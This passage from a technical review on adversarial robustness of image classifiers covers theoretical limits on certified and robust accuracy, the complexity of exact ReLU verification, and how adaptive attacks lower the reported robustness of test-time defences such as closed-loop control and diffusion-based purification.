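The empirical evidence is weak too. Li designed the attacks against a different classifier, a set of decision trees, and tried them on the language models. On HIKARI-2021 they succeeded 1.6% of the time at a radius of 0.05 but never at 0.15. A thorough search could not do worse at the larger radius, because every change permitted at 0.05 is also permitted at 0.15. Li acknowledges the mismatched norms and denominators and calls the comparison a consistency check. Attacks designed against the language models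 would lower the empirical figures, and more votes would raise some of the certified ones. With 1,000 votes, certified accuracy for LLaMA3-8B on HIKARI-2021 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 rose from 81.7% to 85.8%.

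## Theorems on the limits of robustness and verification

The best adversarially trained network classifies 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Certified networks reach about half that accuracy, and loose proofs explain only a small part of the difference. Several theorems offer other explanations. Some concern the data and apply to every classifier, while others concern one method of proof or the time an exact proof takes. All rest on assumptions that real images or trained networks may not meet.

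### Ambiguous images and the 67.49% ceiling

Some inputs could belong to more than one class. If 70% of the animals that would produce a certain blurry photograph are cats and the rest are dogs, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this error over all inputs, and no classifier can have a lower error rate.

Zhang and Sun (2024) extended this idea to robustness in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. A robust classifier must give one answer throughout the neighbourhood of an input, so it can fail near the border between two classes even where every label is certain. They model this requirement by spreading each example's label evenly over its neighbourhood, which blurs the classes into each other, and prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error. Their upper bound on robust accuracy counts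 every blurred input near the border as an error and also subtracts the error due to ambiguity elsewhere. The calculation doesn't depend on a particular classifier, so the bound should apply to true robust accuracy however a network was trained.

The method gives a plausible answer when the distribution of the data is known. On Moons, an artificial dataset with two input values and two crescent-shaped classes, the ceiling at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 is 85.72%. A certified network reached 84.24%, so better training could have added at most 1.5 percentage points.

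The distribution of CIFAR-10 images is unknown, so Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around each known image and adds up the bumps. This gave a ceiling of 67.49% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a quarter of the radius in the 74% result. The table compares this ceiling with measured accuracies.

| CIFAR-10 result | ℓ∞ radius | Kind of evidence | Accuracy |
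|---|---|---|---|
| Certified network trained by Zhang and Sun | 2/255 | proof | 60.1% |
| AD-CERT student | 2/255 | proof | 65.1% |
| Standard-width network from VNN-COMP 2026 | 2/255 | proof, with 6.6% undecided | 66.0% |
| **Zhang and Sun's ceiling** | **2/255** | **estimate** | **67.5%** |
| Smoothed classifier from 2019 | 2/255 | probabilistic proof | 68.2% |
| CC-Dist student | 2/255 | survived AutoAttack | 70.6% |
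| Record holder | 8/255 | survived AutoAttack | 74% |

The difference in radius makes the conflict with the 74% result worse, because a network cannot be more robust at a larger radius. If the ceiling is right, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 650 of the 10,000 test images, and the true number would be larger because the ceiling at 8/255 must be lower than the one at 2/255. That many misses is conceivable, since no verifier has checked the record holder.

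Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, certified 68.2% of the test set at this radius five years before Zhang and Sun published their ceiling. They attacked the smoothed classifier during training, certified it at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, and converted the result to ℓ∞. Their figure exceeds the ceiling by only 0.7 points, or 71 images. Each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being false, which might explain about seven of those images. Random variation in the choice of test images shifts the figure by about half a point, and Salman and colleagues reported the best of many models. The result is therefore evidence against the ceiling but does not refute it.

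There are stronger reasons to doubt the estimate itself. Each image has 3,072 values and the training set has only 50,000 images, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are closer than 0.212 (54/255) in ℓ∞ norm. Changing both images by 2/255 brings them at most 4/255 closer, so the overlap must come mostly from the space that the bumps fill in between the images.

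The formula can also overstate the loss when the distribution is known. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with one class spread evenly over [0, 1] and the other over [1.25, 2.25], and the radius is 0.1. A boundary at 1.125 classifies every input correctly and robustly, so the ceiling should be 100%. But the formula gives about 99.4%, because it counts inputs from the blurred distribution, some of which lie outside both classes.

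Zhang and Sun respond to the evidence that classes are well separated by arguing that cameras and compression lose information, and that people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But a single dissenting vote on an image adds little to the Bayes error. They estimate the ordinary Bayes error at between 3.1% and 5.2% for their two image datasets, so ambiguity accounts for only a small part of the 32.5 points that the ceiling removes. The small human test by Bartoldson and colleagues also suggested that people's accuracy would level off near 90% at four times the radius. The 67.49% ceiling is probably too low, although some ceiling below 100% must exist.

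### Tolerating a few failures

Robust accuracy has a higher upper bound when the guarantee is weaker. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Zhang and Sun count a prediction as robust if at most a fraction κ of random points in the input's neighbourhood receive a different class. They require κ < ½ so that at most one class can qualify. They prove that an optimal classifier gives each input the most common class among the predictions around it. An input whose prediction differs from most of those around it already fails the test, so switching it to the majority class doesn't lower robust accuracy. The upper bound rises with κ, and training for this kind of robustness lowers accuracy by only about five percentage points at κ = 0.1.

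Under an optimal classifier, every input that passes also has a provable, absolute guarantee within a smaller neighbourhood. Two inputs that are close together share most of their neighbours, so the vote cannot change abruptly between them.

The smaller neighbourhood can be tiny. Consider a linear classifier that gives all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equal weight. Random changes of up to ε per value largely cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of 32ε. About 90% of them therefore stay on the correct side of a boundary that is 41ε away, measured by that sum. An attacker can reach the same boundary by shifting every value by only ε/75 in the same direction, because the shifts add up. For ε = 8/255, that is about a tenth of a brightness step. Probabilistic robustness is therefore a reasonable goal for sensor noise but offers little protection against an attacker.

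### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the class. For example, there might be 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

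An attacker who can change each value by 0.06 can move all the weak features to the other class's mean. In undisturbed data, the strong and weak features disagree on only about 5% of inputs, and a classifier must side with the weak features on about four-fifths of these to reach 99% accuracy. The attacker can make the other 95% look just like them, so the classifier sides with the weak features on about four-fifths of those too, and gets them wrong. The theorem limits robust accuracy to 0.95/0.05, or 19, times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

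The proof requires the two classes to overlap once the attacker has moved them. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that common image datasets don't meet this condition. In CIFAR-10, training images of different classes are at least 54/255 apart, so a function that assigns each point to the class of the nearest training image is correct and stable within 27/255 of every training image, more than three times the standard radius. Test images were also at least 0.220 away from training images of other classes. In MNIST, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.737, and the usual radius is 0.1. Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy are compatible on these datasets, and that the trade-off comes from training methods.

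Separation proves that a suitable function exists for the images in the dataset, but it doesn't show how to find one that works on new images. Giving each CIFAR-10 test image the label of the nearest training image, measured by raw pixels, is correct less than 40% of the time, because images of the same class are also far apart. For a different artificial problem, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

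The observed trade-off fits this explanation. Robust CIFAR-10 networks lose several points of clean accuracy, but more data and computation have raised both clean and robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues report that the 74% network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers' scaling law predicts that reaching the plateau near 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. If that forecast is roughly right, a robust and accurate classifier could exist but be out of reach of current training methods.

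### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

In another group of theorems from 2018, Gilmer, Shafahi, Mahloujifar and their colleagues, among others, derived the existence of adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The simplest version assumes that inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, the error region that leaves the other inputs farthest away has a flat boundary, 2.33 units from the centre of the distribution. Even then, half of all inputs lie within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33 of an error.

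With 3,072 values, a typical input has a length of about 55, so a change of roughly 4% of that length is enough to reach an error from half the inputs. Better accuracy increases this distance slowly, from 2.33 to only 4.75 for a classifier that errs on one input in a million. Under these assumptions, no training method or architecture can give most inputs a large radius unless the classifier makes almost no errors.

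Real images are far from this distribution, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and most combinations of pixel values look like static. Shafahi and colleagues proved a version for any class whose probability density stays below a cap, but a class packed into a tiny part of the space needs a very high cap, which can make the conclusion uninformative. In 2019 Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the effect from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found it too weak to account for the errors that attacks cause in the best networks.

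The theorems also apply to people, since a person who labels images is a classifier. The human test at 8/255 suggests that people resist most of these changes. However, that test used attacks designed to fool networks, and attacks designed to fool people might succeed more often.

### What interval and convex bounds cannot prove

Even if a network is robust, a particular method may be unable to prove it. In 2021 Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network classifying just three points, there is a true statement about its behaviour around those points that interval bounds cannot prove. The difficulty arises with functions that rise and then fall. A network builds these by having one neuron cancel another, and interval bounds do not account for this cancellation.

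An earlier theorem by the same three researchers states that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network closely approximates the function and has nearly exact interval bounds over every box. This positive result is compatible with the negative one because it allows a small error, while the negative theorem requires a specification to be met exactly. Interval bounds therefore don't rule out a certifiable network, but the construction can require an enormous one, and the theorem doesn't show how to train a practical one.

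Bounding each ReLU with straight lines gives tighter bounds, but they can still be inexact. For example, the larger of two numbers x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both lie between 0 and 1, the input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, and the best straight line above the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that for simple functions of several inputs, such as this one, no ReLU network has exact bounds if the verifier relaxes each neuron separately, so rewriting the network cannot completely remove the error.

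This barrier limits single-pass verifiers. In 2019, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that such relaxations allow on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The bounds closed little of the gap between proofs and attacks, so choosing better lines would not have helped much.

Branch and bound overcomes the barrier by splitting the problem into cases. When the verifier treats x ≥ y and x ≤ y separately, the function reduces to x or y, and the bound is exact. Mao and colleagues (2026) found that bounding several neurons jointly is also incomplete on its own, but becomes complete if the verifier splits the input region or adds suitable neurons to the network.

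### Certifiable networks exist

Lipschitz networks give a more direct reason to think that making a classifier's robustness provable need not reduce it. For any two-class classifier, each input can be scored by its distance from the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input by r changes this score by at most r, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the certified radius equals the true robust radius. Every robust two-class classifier therefore has a counterpart that makes the same decisions and can certify all of its robustness.

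A network can approximate this counterpart. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks that constrain their weights and sort their values in small groups can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Such networks can match any two output values at two inputs, provided the values respect the limit on slope, and they can take the maximum or minimum of two functions they already represent. Combining enough of these functions approximates the whole target function. Brau and colleagues note that the theorem applies to the ℓ∞ norm and that extending it to ℓ2 is not straightforward.

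If the 74% network is as robust as it looks, certifiable networks with similar robustness probably exist too, although the theorem covers only single-output functions and doesn't limit the size of those networks. An engineer could not simply copy the distances from the 74% network, because finding the exact distance to its decision boundary is as hard as verifying the network exactly.

### Smoothing in many dimensions

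Randomized smoothing has a different weakness with ℓ∞ certificates. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all d values of an input at once by up to ε each, which can move the input an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. The noise has to be large enough to hide that shift. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise distribution, Gaussian or not, that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for all base classifiers must add noise to almost every pixel, and that this noise must grow in proportion to ε√d.

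The table gives the noise that Gaussian smoothing needs if the base classifier correctly classifies 99% of the noisy copies of an input. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Image size | ℓ∞ radius | Equivalent ℓ2 radius | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 8/255 | 12.2 | 5.2 |

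A noise level of 0.19 leaves many images recognisable, so Salman and colleagues could certify 68.2% at 2/255. At a noise level of 5.2, the noise is five times the brightness range.

Larger images also tolerate more noise, so the last row is not as bad as it looks. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels turns a 224-pixel image into a 32-pixel one and divides the noise by 7, from 5.2 to about 0.75. Certifying an ImageNet photograph at 8/255 is therefore about as hard as recognising a thumbnail of it under the noise in the CIFAR-10 row. Higher resolution doesn't make the problem harder, but the fine detail it adds helps little.

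The theorem also assumes that the certificate must hold for every base classifier with the same vote. A proof that used more information about the actual network could give a larger radius.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

The remaining limit is on computation. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Deciding whether a region contains an adversarial example is in NP, because running the network on a proposed example confirms whether it is adversarial. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates quickly into it. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A verifier is usually asked the opposite question, whether a region is free of adversarial examples, but an exact answer to either question settles the other.

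The proof translates 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", into a network. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact translation. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not C" becomes 1 − C. For each clause, three ReLUs compute how far each of its terms exceeds ½, and the network multiplies each result by ⅔. A fourth ReLU computes how far the average of the three terms exceeds ⅓, and the network subtracts the result.

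| True terms in the clause | From the first three ReLUs | From the fourth ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | −⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | −⅔ | ⅓ |

Each satisfied clause adds ⅓ to the output, and an unsatisfied one adds nothing. Soltanalian also proves that rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so fractional inputs can't exceed the highest output that 0/1 inputs reach. With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 only if some assignment satisfies them all. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output always stays below m/3 could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

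Even very simple networks are hard to verify. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that even approximating a network's maximum output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

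Soltanalian proves that the hard networks remain hard to verify when noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 is added to every weight, assuming that randomized algorithms cannot solve all NP problems quickly. The hardness therefore does not depend on exact coincidences between weights that a little noise would destroy. The proof starts from puzzles in which either all the clauses can be satisfied or at most nine-tenths of them can. The network's maximum output differs between the two cases by at least m/30, where m is the number of clauses. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but it is almost always too small to bridge that difference. The chance that noise changes the correct answer to the verification problem is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the smallest puzzles in the proof, with 64 clauses.

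All these theorems concern the worst case. They rule out an exact verifier that is fast on every network, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that trained networks are typically hard to verify. The best verifiers solve most contest benchmarks, including networks built from logic puzzles, and developers can choose networks that are easy to certify, as LipNeXt's designers did. The worst case matters more when an untrustworthy supplier may have deliberately made a network hard to check or planted a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

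### The refuted hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how slow exact verification must be. Researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get specific running times. Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced it in 1999, and hypothesized that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant.

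Froese and colleagues showed that, if the hypothesis holds, brute-force verification is close to the best possible method. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each one, so a program can verify the network by checking the regions one by one. With d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons, there can be around n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can make the exponent grow substantially more slowly with d when the number of layers is fixed, or with ℓ when the number of inputs is fixed. They derived similar bounds for computing Lipschitz constants.

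In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false, along with a computer-checked version. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, reports that the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation that one of its Claude models discovered.

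The running-time bounds by Froese and colleagues are therefore no longer proven. They may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The group's other hardness results, including NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness, don't depend on the hypothesis. W[1]-hardness is strong evidence that the exponent on the network's size must grow with the number of inputs. It doesn't establish how fast the exponent grows, which is why the running-time bounds needed the hypothesis.

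OpenAI's algorithm is unlikely to make existing verifiers faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of the algorithm with the best proved bound is still an exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Translating a network into a logic puzzle also adds many true-or-false variables to represent its arithmetic. Fortnow notes that such growth already prevents the algorithm from improving on the best methods for the travelling salesman problem.

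The lost bounds were already a poor guide to how hard verification is in practice. The collision-avoidance networks in VNN-COMP have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives an upper limit of 50³⁰ regions, or about 10⁵¹. The best verifiers still solve every instance quickly, because good bounds let them discard most regions without examining them.

Exact verification remains NP-complete however fast 3-SAT turns out to be, because that status depends on polynomial-time translations between problems, such as the one from clauses to ReLUs. An algorithm for 3-SAT would make exact verification fast in general only if it ran in polynomial time, and the new algorithms are far slower. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*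 (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

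## Experiments with models that correct themselves while running

The known theorems do not rule out classifiers far more robust than today's certified networks. Some researchers have tried to build them by correcting each input, or the network's activations, during prediction. Their first tests often showed very large robustness gains, but most shrank or vanished once attackers took the correction into account.

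### Closed-loop control

In their closed-loop control method, Chen and colleagues assume that normal data, and the activations they produce at each layer, lie near curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the spaces around them. They locate these surfaces by training autoencoders, small networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it. The autoencoders are trained only on clean images, so they rebuild normal activations accurately and abnormal ones poorly. The size of the error indicates how far the activations lie from the surface.

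Let xₜ be the activations entering layer t, with x₀ the image itself. Let Fₜ be the layer's calculation and Eₜ its autoencoder. The controller adds a correction uₜ before the layer runs, so that xₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(xₜ + uₜ). It searches for the corrections that minimise the sum, over all layers, of

½‖Eₜ(xₜ + uₜ) − (xₜ + uₜ)‖² + (c/2)‖uₜ‖².

The first term penalises distance from the surface, and the second penalises large corrections. Chen and colleagues set c to 0.001, which makes the penalty on corrections very small. The search has four steps.

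1. Set each correction to the difference between the autoencoder's output and its input, which moves the activations straight to the estimated surface.
2. Run the network forward with these corrections in place.
3. Go back through the layers from last to first. At each one, adjust the correction ten times to lower the total, including its effect on later layers.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 three times in all, then read off the predicted class.

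### What the correction leaves behind

Any disturbance to the image has a part z⊥ that points away from the surface and a part z∥ that runs along it. Suppose the surface is flat and the off-surface part has length a. A correction of length u in the opposite direction costs ½(a − u)² + (c/2)u². This is lowest at u = a/(1 + c), which leaves a length of αa, where α = c/(1 + c). If every layer is orthogonal, and so preserves lengths, each layer repeats the reduction. After t layers, the squared distance between the corrected activations and the clean ones is exactly

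α²ᵗ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖².

With c = 0.001, α is also about 0.001. If a disturbance of length 0.5 has a component of 0.4 pointing off the surface and one of 0.3 running along it, one layer cuts the 0.4 to 0.0004. Neither that layer nor later ones change the 0.3, because a point that has moved along the surface is still on it and the autoencoder has no error to correct.

For ordinary nonlinear networks, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound instead of an exact formula. The bound has extra terms that grow with the curvature of the surfaces and layers, and holds only for small disturbances. It also assumes the true surface is known, so it explains how the method works but doesn't certify any prediction.

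An attacker who knew about the controller would change the input along the surface. For a linear classifier whose boundary points in a random direction, and a surface with one-hundredth as many dimensions as the input, Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that moving inputs back to the surface makes the smallest successful ℓ2 change about ten times as large. Testing with an attack designed for the unprotected classifier would overstate this gain. That attack pushes straight towards the boundary, so only about a tenth of the push runs along the surface and survives the correction. The surviving part is also only about a tenth as efficient at lowering the score, which leaves the attack with about a hundredth of its original effect. An attack of the same size made entirely along the surface would keep about a tenth, so the test would make the classifier look 100 times harder to fool when it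 is only about 10 times harder.

Chen and colleagues saw a related effect when they replaced the image autoencoder with a flat subspace and varied its dimension. A subspace with too few dimensions lost detail that the classifier needed, while one with too many also contained the attacker's changes, and the gain in robustness shrank.

### Results against an unaware attacker

Chen and colleagues attacked the networks with AutoAttack, using an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for TinyImageNet. The table compares each network with and without the controller.

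| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy, without → with | Accuracy under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-8 | ordinary | 95.4% → 92.6% | 0% → 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-8 | adversarial | 85.1% → 87.7% | 48.1% → 64.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 79.5% → 75.8% | 0.04% → 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | adversarial | 57.0% → 56.8% | 25.0% → 30.8% |
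| TinyImageNet, EfficientNet-b0 | ordinary | 57.7% → 59.9% | 0.2% → 46.1% |

The rise from 0% to 75.39% is the largest in the paper under ℓ∞ attacks. The other four ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 64% to 65%. Chen and colleagues attribute the much smaller gains on CIFAR-100 to the difficulty of modelling 100 classes with one surface.

In all these tests the attacker had full access to the network but did not know about the controller. The 75.39% is therefore the share of images that the corrected system classified correctly when the attacks were designed against the network without its controller. It can't be compared with the 74% record for adversarial training, where the attacks target the same network that makes the prediction.

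One warning sign in the results is that, with the controller added, the ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-8 withstood the attacks 11 points more often than the adversarially trained one. A likely reason is that attacks on a weak network can succeed with fragile, off-surface changes, which the controller then removes. Attacks on a robust network need changes that look more like real differences between images, and the controller removes fewer of these.

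### Nine defences under adaptive attack

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine methods that alter the input or the network during prediction. They assumed an attacker who knew about the correction and had access to all the networks involved. The nine included the first version of closed-loop control, which Chen, Li and Zhang published in 2021.

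That version was much weaker than its successor. The 2021 paper reported 50% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 11% at 8/255, both against an attacker unaware of the defense. It argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to drive every correction to zero and because the gradient of the whole search was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues rejected both arguments, since a corrected network can still be wrong when the corrections are large, and an attacker can use an approximate gradient.

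No trained network was available, so Croce and colleagues trained their own. It had 34.5% accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255 under the original attack, which did not account for the controller. They then used an attack that runs the controller, holds its corrections fixed, and computes the gradient of the final pass through the network. This is an example of BPDA, which replaces a step with a simpler stand-in when calculating the gradient. Accuracy fell to 9.5%, and a stronger form of PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

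The table gives all nine results on CIFAR-10. The radius is 8/255 except for closed-loop control.

| Defence | Time per prediction | Under earlier attacks | Under adaptive attack | Same network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| HD | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
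| Contrastive purification | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ATLD+ | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Closed-loop control, 2021 (2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| ADP | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |

The first five defences were added to networks that were already robust. None of them helped, and four made the network weaker. Three of those four losses were two points or less, so it is safer to call the defences useless than harmful.

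The anti-adversary defence shows how a useless correction can look effective. It changes each image to make the classifier more confident in the answer it already gives. This almost never changes the answer, so the decision boundary stays where it was. But the scores become so extreme that they give little useful information to attacks that rely on them. An attack that used only the predicted class reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence.

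AutoAttack's default behavior inflated some of the other figures. When AutoAttack fails to fool a network on an image, it returns the original image unchanged. A test that runs AutoAttack on a robust network and reuses the output against the corrected system therefore uses mostly clean images. SODEF scored 60.9% in such a test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues also reused the altered images from failed attacks.

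As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an adaptive test of the 2022 version of closed-loop control. This version models the surfaces with autoencoders instead of flat subspaces and did far better against attackers unaware of the defense, so the 5.6% figure is not an estimate of how it would do. But it still adds corrections to activations, so the attack that defeated the first version should work on it with few changes. A large drop from 75.39% seems likely.

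### Purifying inputs with diffusion models

ADP was the only one of the nine to add substantial robustness under adaptive attack, raising accuracy from 0% to 33.7%. It adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model, leaving the classifier unchanged. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) does the same with a diffusion model. The noise is meant to overwhelm the attacker's pattern, and the denoising to restore a normal image. Unlike denoised smoothing, DiffPure classifies a single purified copy and has no certificate.

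DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. An attacker needs the gradient of the whole purification process, which can involve a hundred or more denoising steps. Computing that gradient directly can take too much memory, so DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving an equation numerically, but the numerical errors can mislead the attack. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed the gradient of a shortened purification with fewer steps. In their tests with PGD, using this gradient reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%.

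Other purifiers did worse. The accuracy of GDMP, which also uses diffusion, fell from 75.59% to 24.06% when Lee and Kim replaced BPDA with more direct gradients. DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to 0%. AutoAttack was also too weak for these randomised systems. It left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than a PGD attack that averaged each gradient over 20 noise draws. *ADBM* (2024) retested DiffPure with full gradients and measured 45.83% accuracy, close to Lee and Kim's result.

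### How much protection comes from randomness

Averaging over noise draws gives the attacker a change that works moderately well against many of them. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how much better an attacker could do by knowing the noise in advance. On CIFAR-10, their diffusion purifier had 71.9% accuracy under plain PGD, 59.3% when the attack averaged over draws, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the exact noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, knowing the noise reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%.

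Purification also did not restore the original image. A typical attacked CIFAR-10 image was an ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the original before purification and 3.64 afterward. Most of that movement came from the purifier's own noise. With the noise fixed, purification pulled nearby images together, shrinking a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 to 0.24. Yuezhang and Wei found that this compression predicts how much robustness remains when the attacker knows the noise. Their analysis indicates that the compression acts mainly in directions off the surface of normal images and largely preserves movement along that surface. Closed-loop control has the same limitation, though it works by a different mechanism.

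If a system draws fresh, secret noise for each image, an attacker can't know the noise, so 23.7% is too low an estimate of accuracy against a single attempt. But 59.3% is probably too high, because averaging over more draws could produce a stronger attack. The accuracy against the best single attempt is probably between the two.

Many attackers can also try more than once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that testing each attacked image once understates this risk. If an image fools a randomised system 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten submissions will succeed.

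In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in all the earlier software that computed gradients, then combined more accurate gradients with repeated attempts. They scored each purifier in two ways. Under the stricter rule, an attack succeeds if any one of several purified copies is misclassified. Under the other, the attack must change the copies' majority vote. The table gives their results on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The earlier figures come from various tests and don't always use the same classifier.

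| Purifier | Earlier figure | Copies | No copy misclassified | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.6% | 10 | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 10 | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.7% | 128 | 2.7% | 25.8% |

MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The original evaluation didn't compute gradients through that guidance, so the attack had almost no information about how to change the input. The strict test is also harsher for MimicDiffusion than for the others because it allows 128 attempts instead of ten.

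Voting more than doubled DiffPure's accuracy, so it is a better way to use the purifier than relying on one purified copy. However, it didn't help against another attack by Kassis and colleagues, which makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels and limits a measure of visible difference instead of the ℓ∞ norm. Under majority voting, this attack left DiffPure and GDMP with at most 3.13% accuracy. When the classifier behind DiffPure was adversarially trained, accuracy was only 0.78%. These results don't contradict the table, because they fall outside the ℓ∞ threat model, but they show that its percentages may be a poor guide to accuracy against attackers who ignore that limit.

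### The best recent results

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute over randomness by making the purifier deterministic. The method searches near each input for an image that a denoiser can reconstruct with little error after noise is added. The search also favours images whose neighbours have low error, because an isolated image with low error may reflect a flaw in the denoiser. The noise samples stay fixed. Hoang and colleagues report significant gains in robustness over earlier purifiers against an attacker who knows these samples.

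Accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise may not be the reliable lower bound they describe, because that attacker can still search badly. In Lee and Kim's tests, more direct gradients lowered GDMP's accuracy by 51 points, and a better search could lower this method's accuracy too.

The highest recent figure comes from *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, which trains a randomised network by a method called oscillatory predictive learning. It reports robust accuracy of 50.44% on CIFAR-100 and 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 71.29% for the best earlier randomised defence and the 74% record for adversarial training, but it comes from AutoAttack's version for randomised systems, with gradients averaged over 20 draws. AutoAttack badly overestimated DiffPure's robustness, so the result doesn't establish a new record until others have tested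 the network with attacks designed for it.

Purifiers tested with stronger attacks score lower. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) used 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 draws at each step. Its best variant reached 29.91% on CIFAR-100 and 55.90% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. ADBM had reached 47.90% on SVHN.

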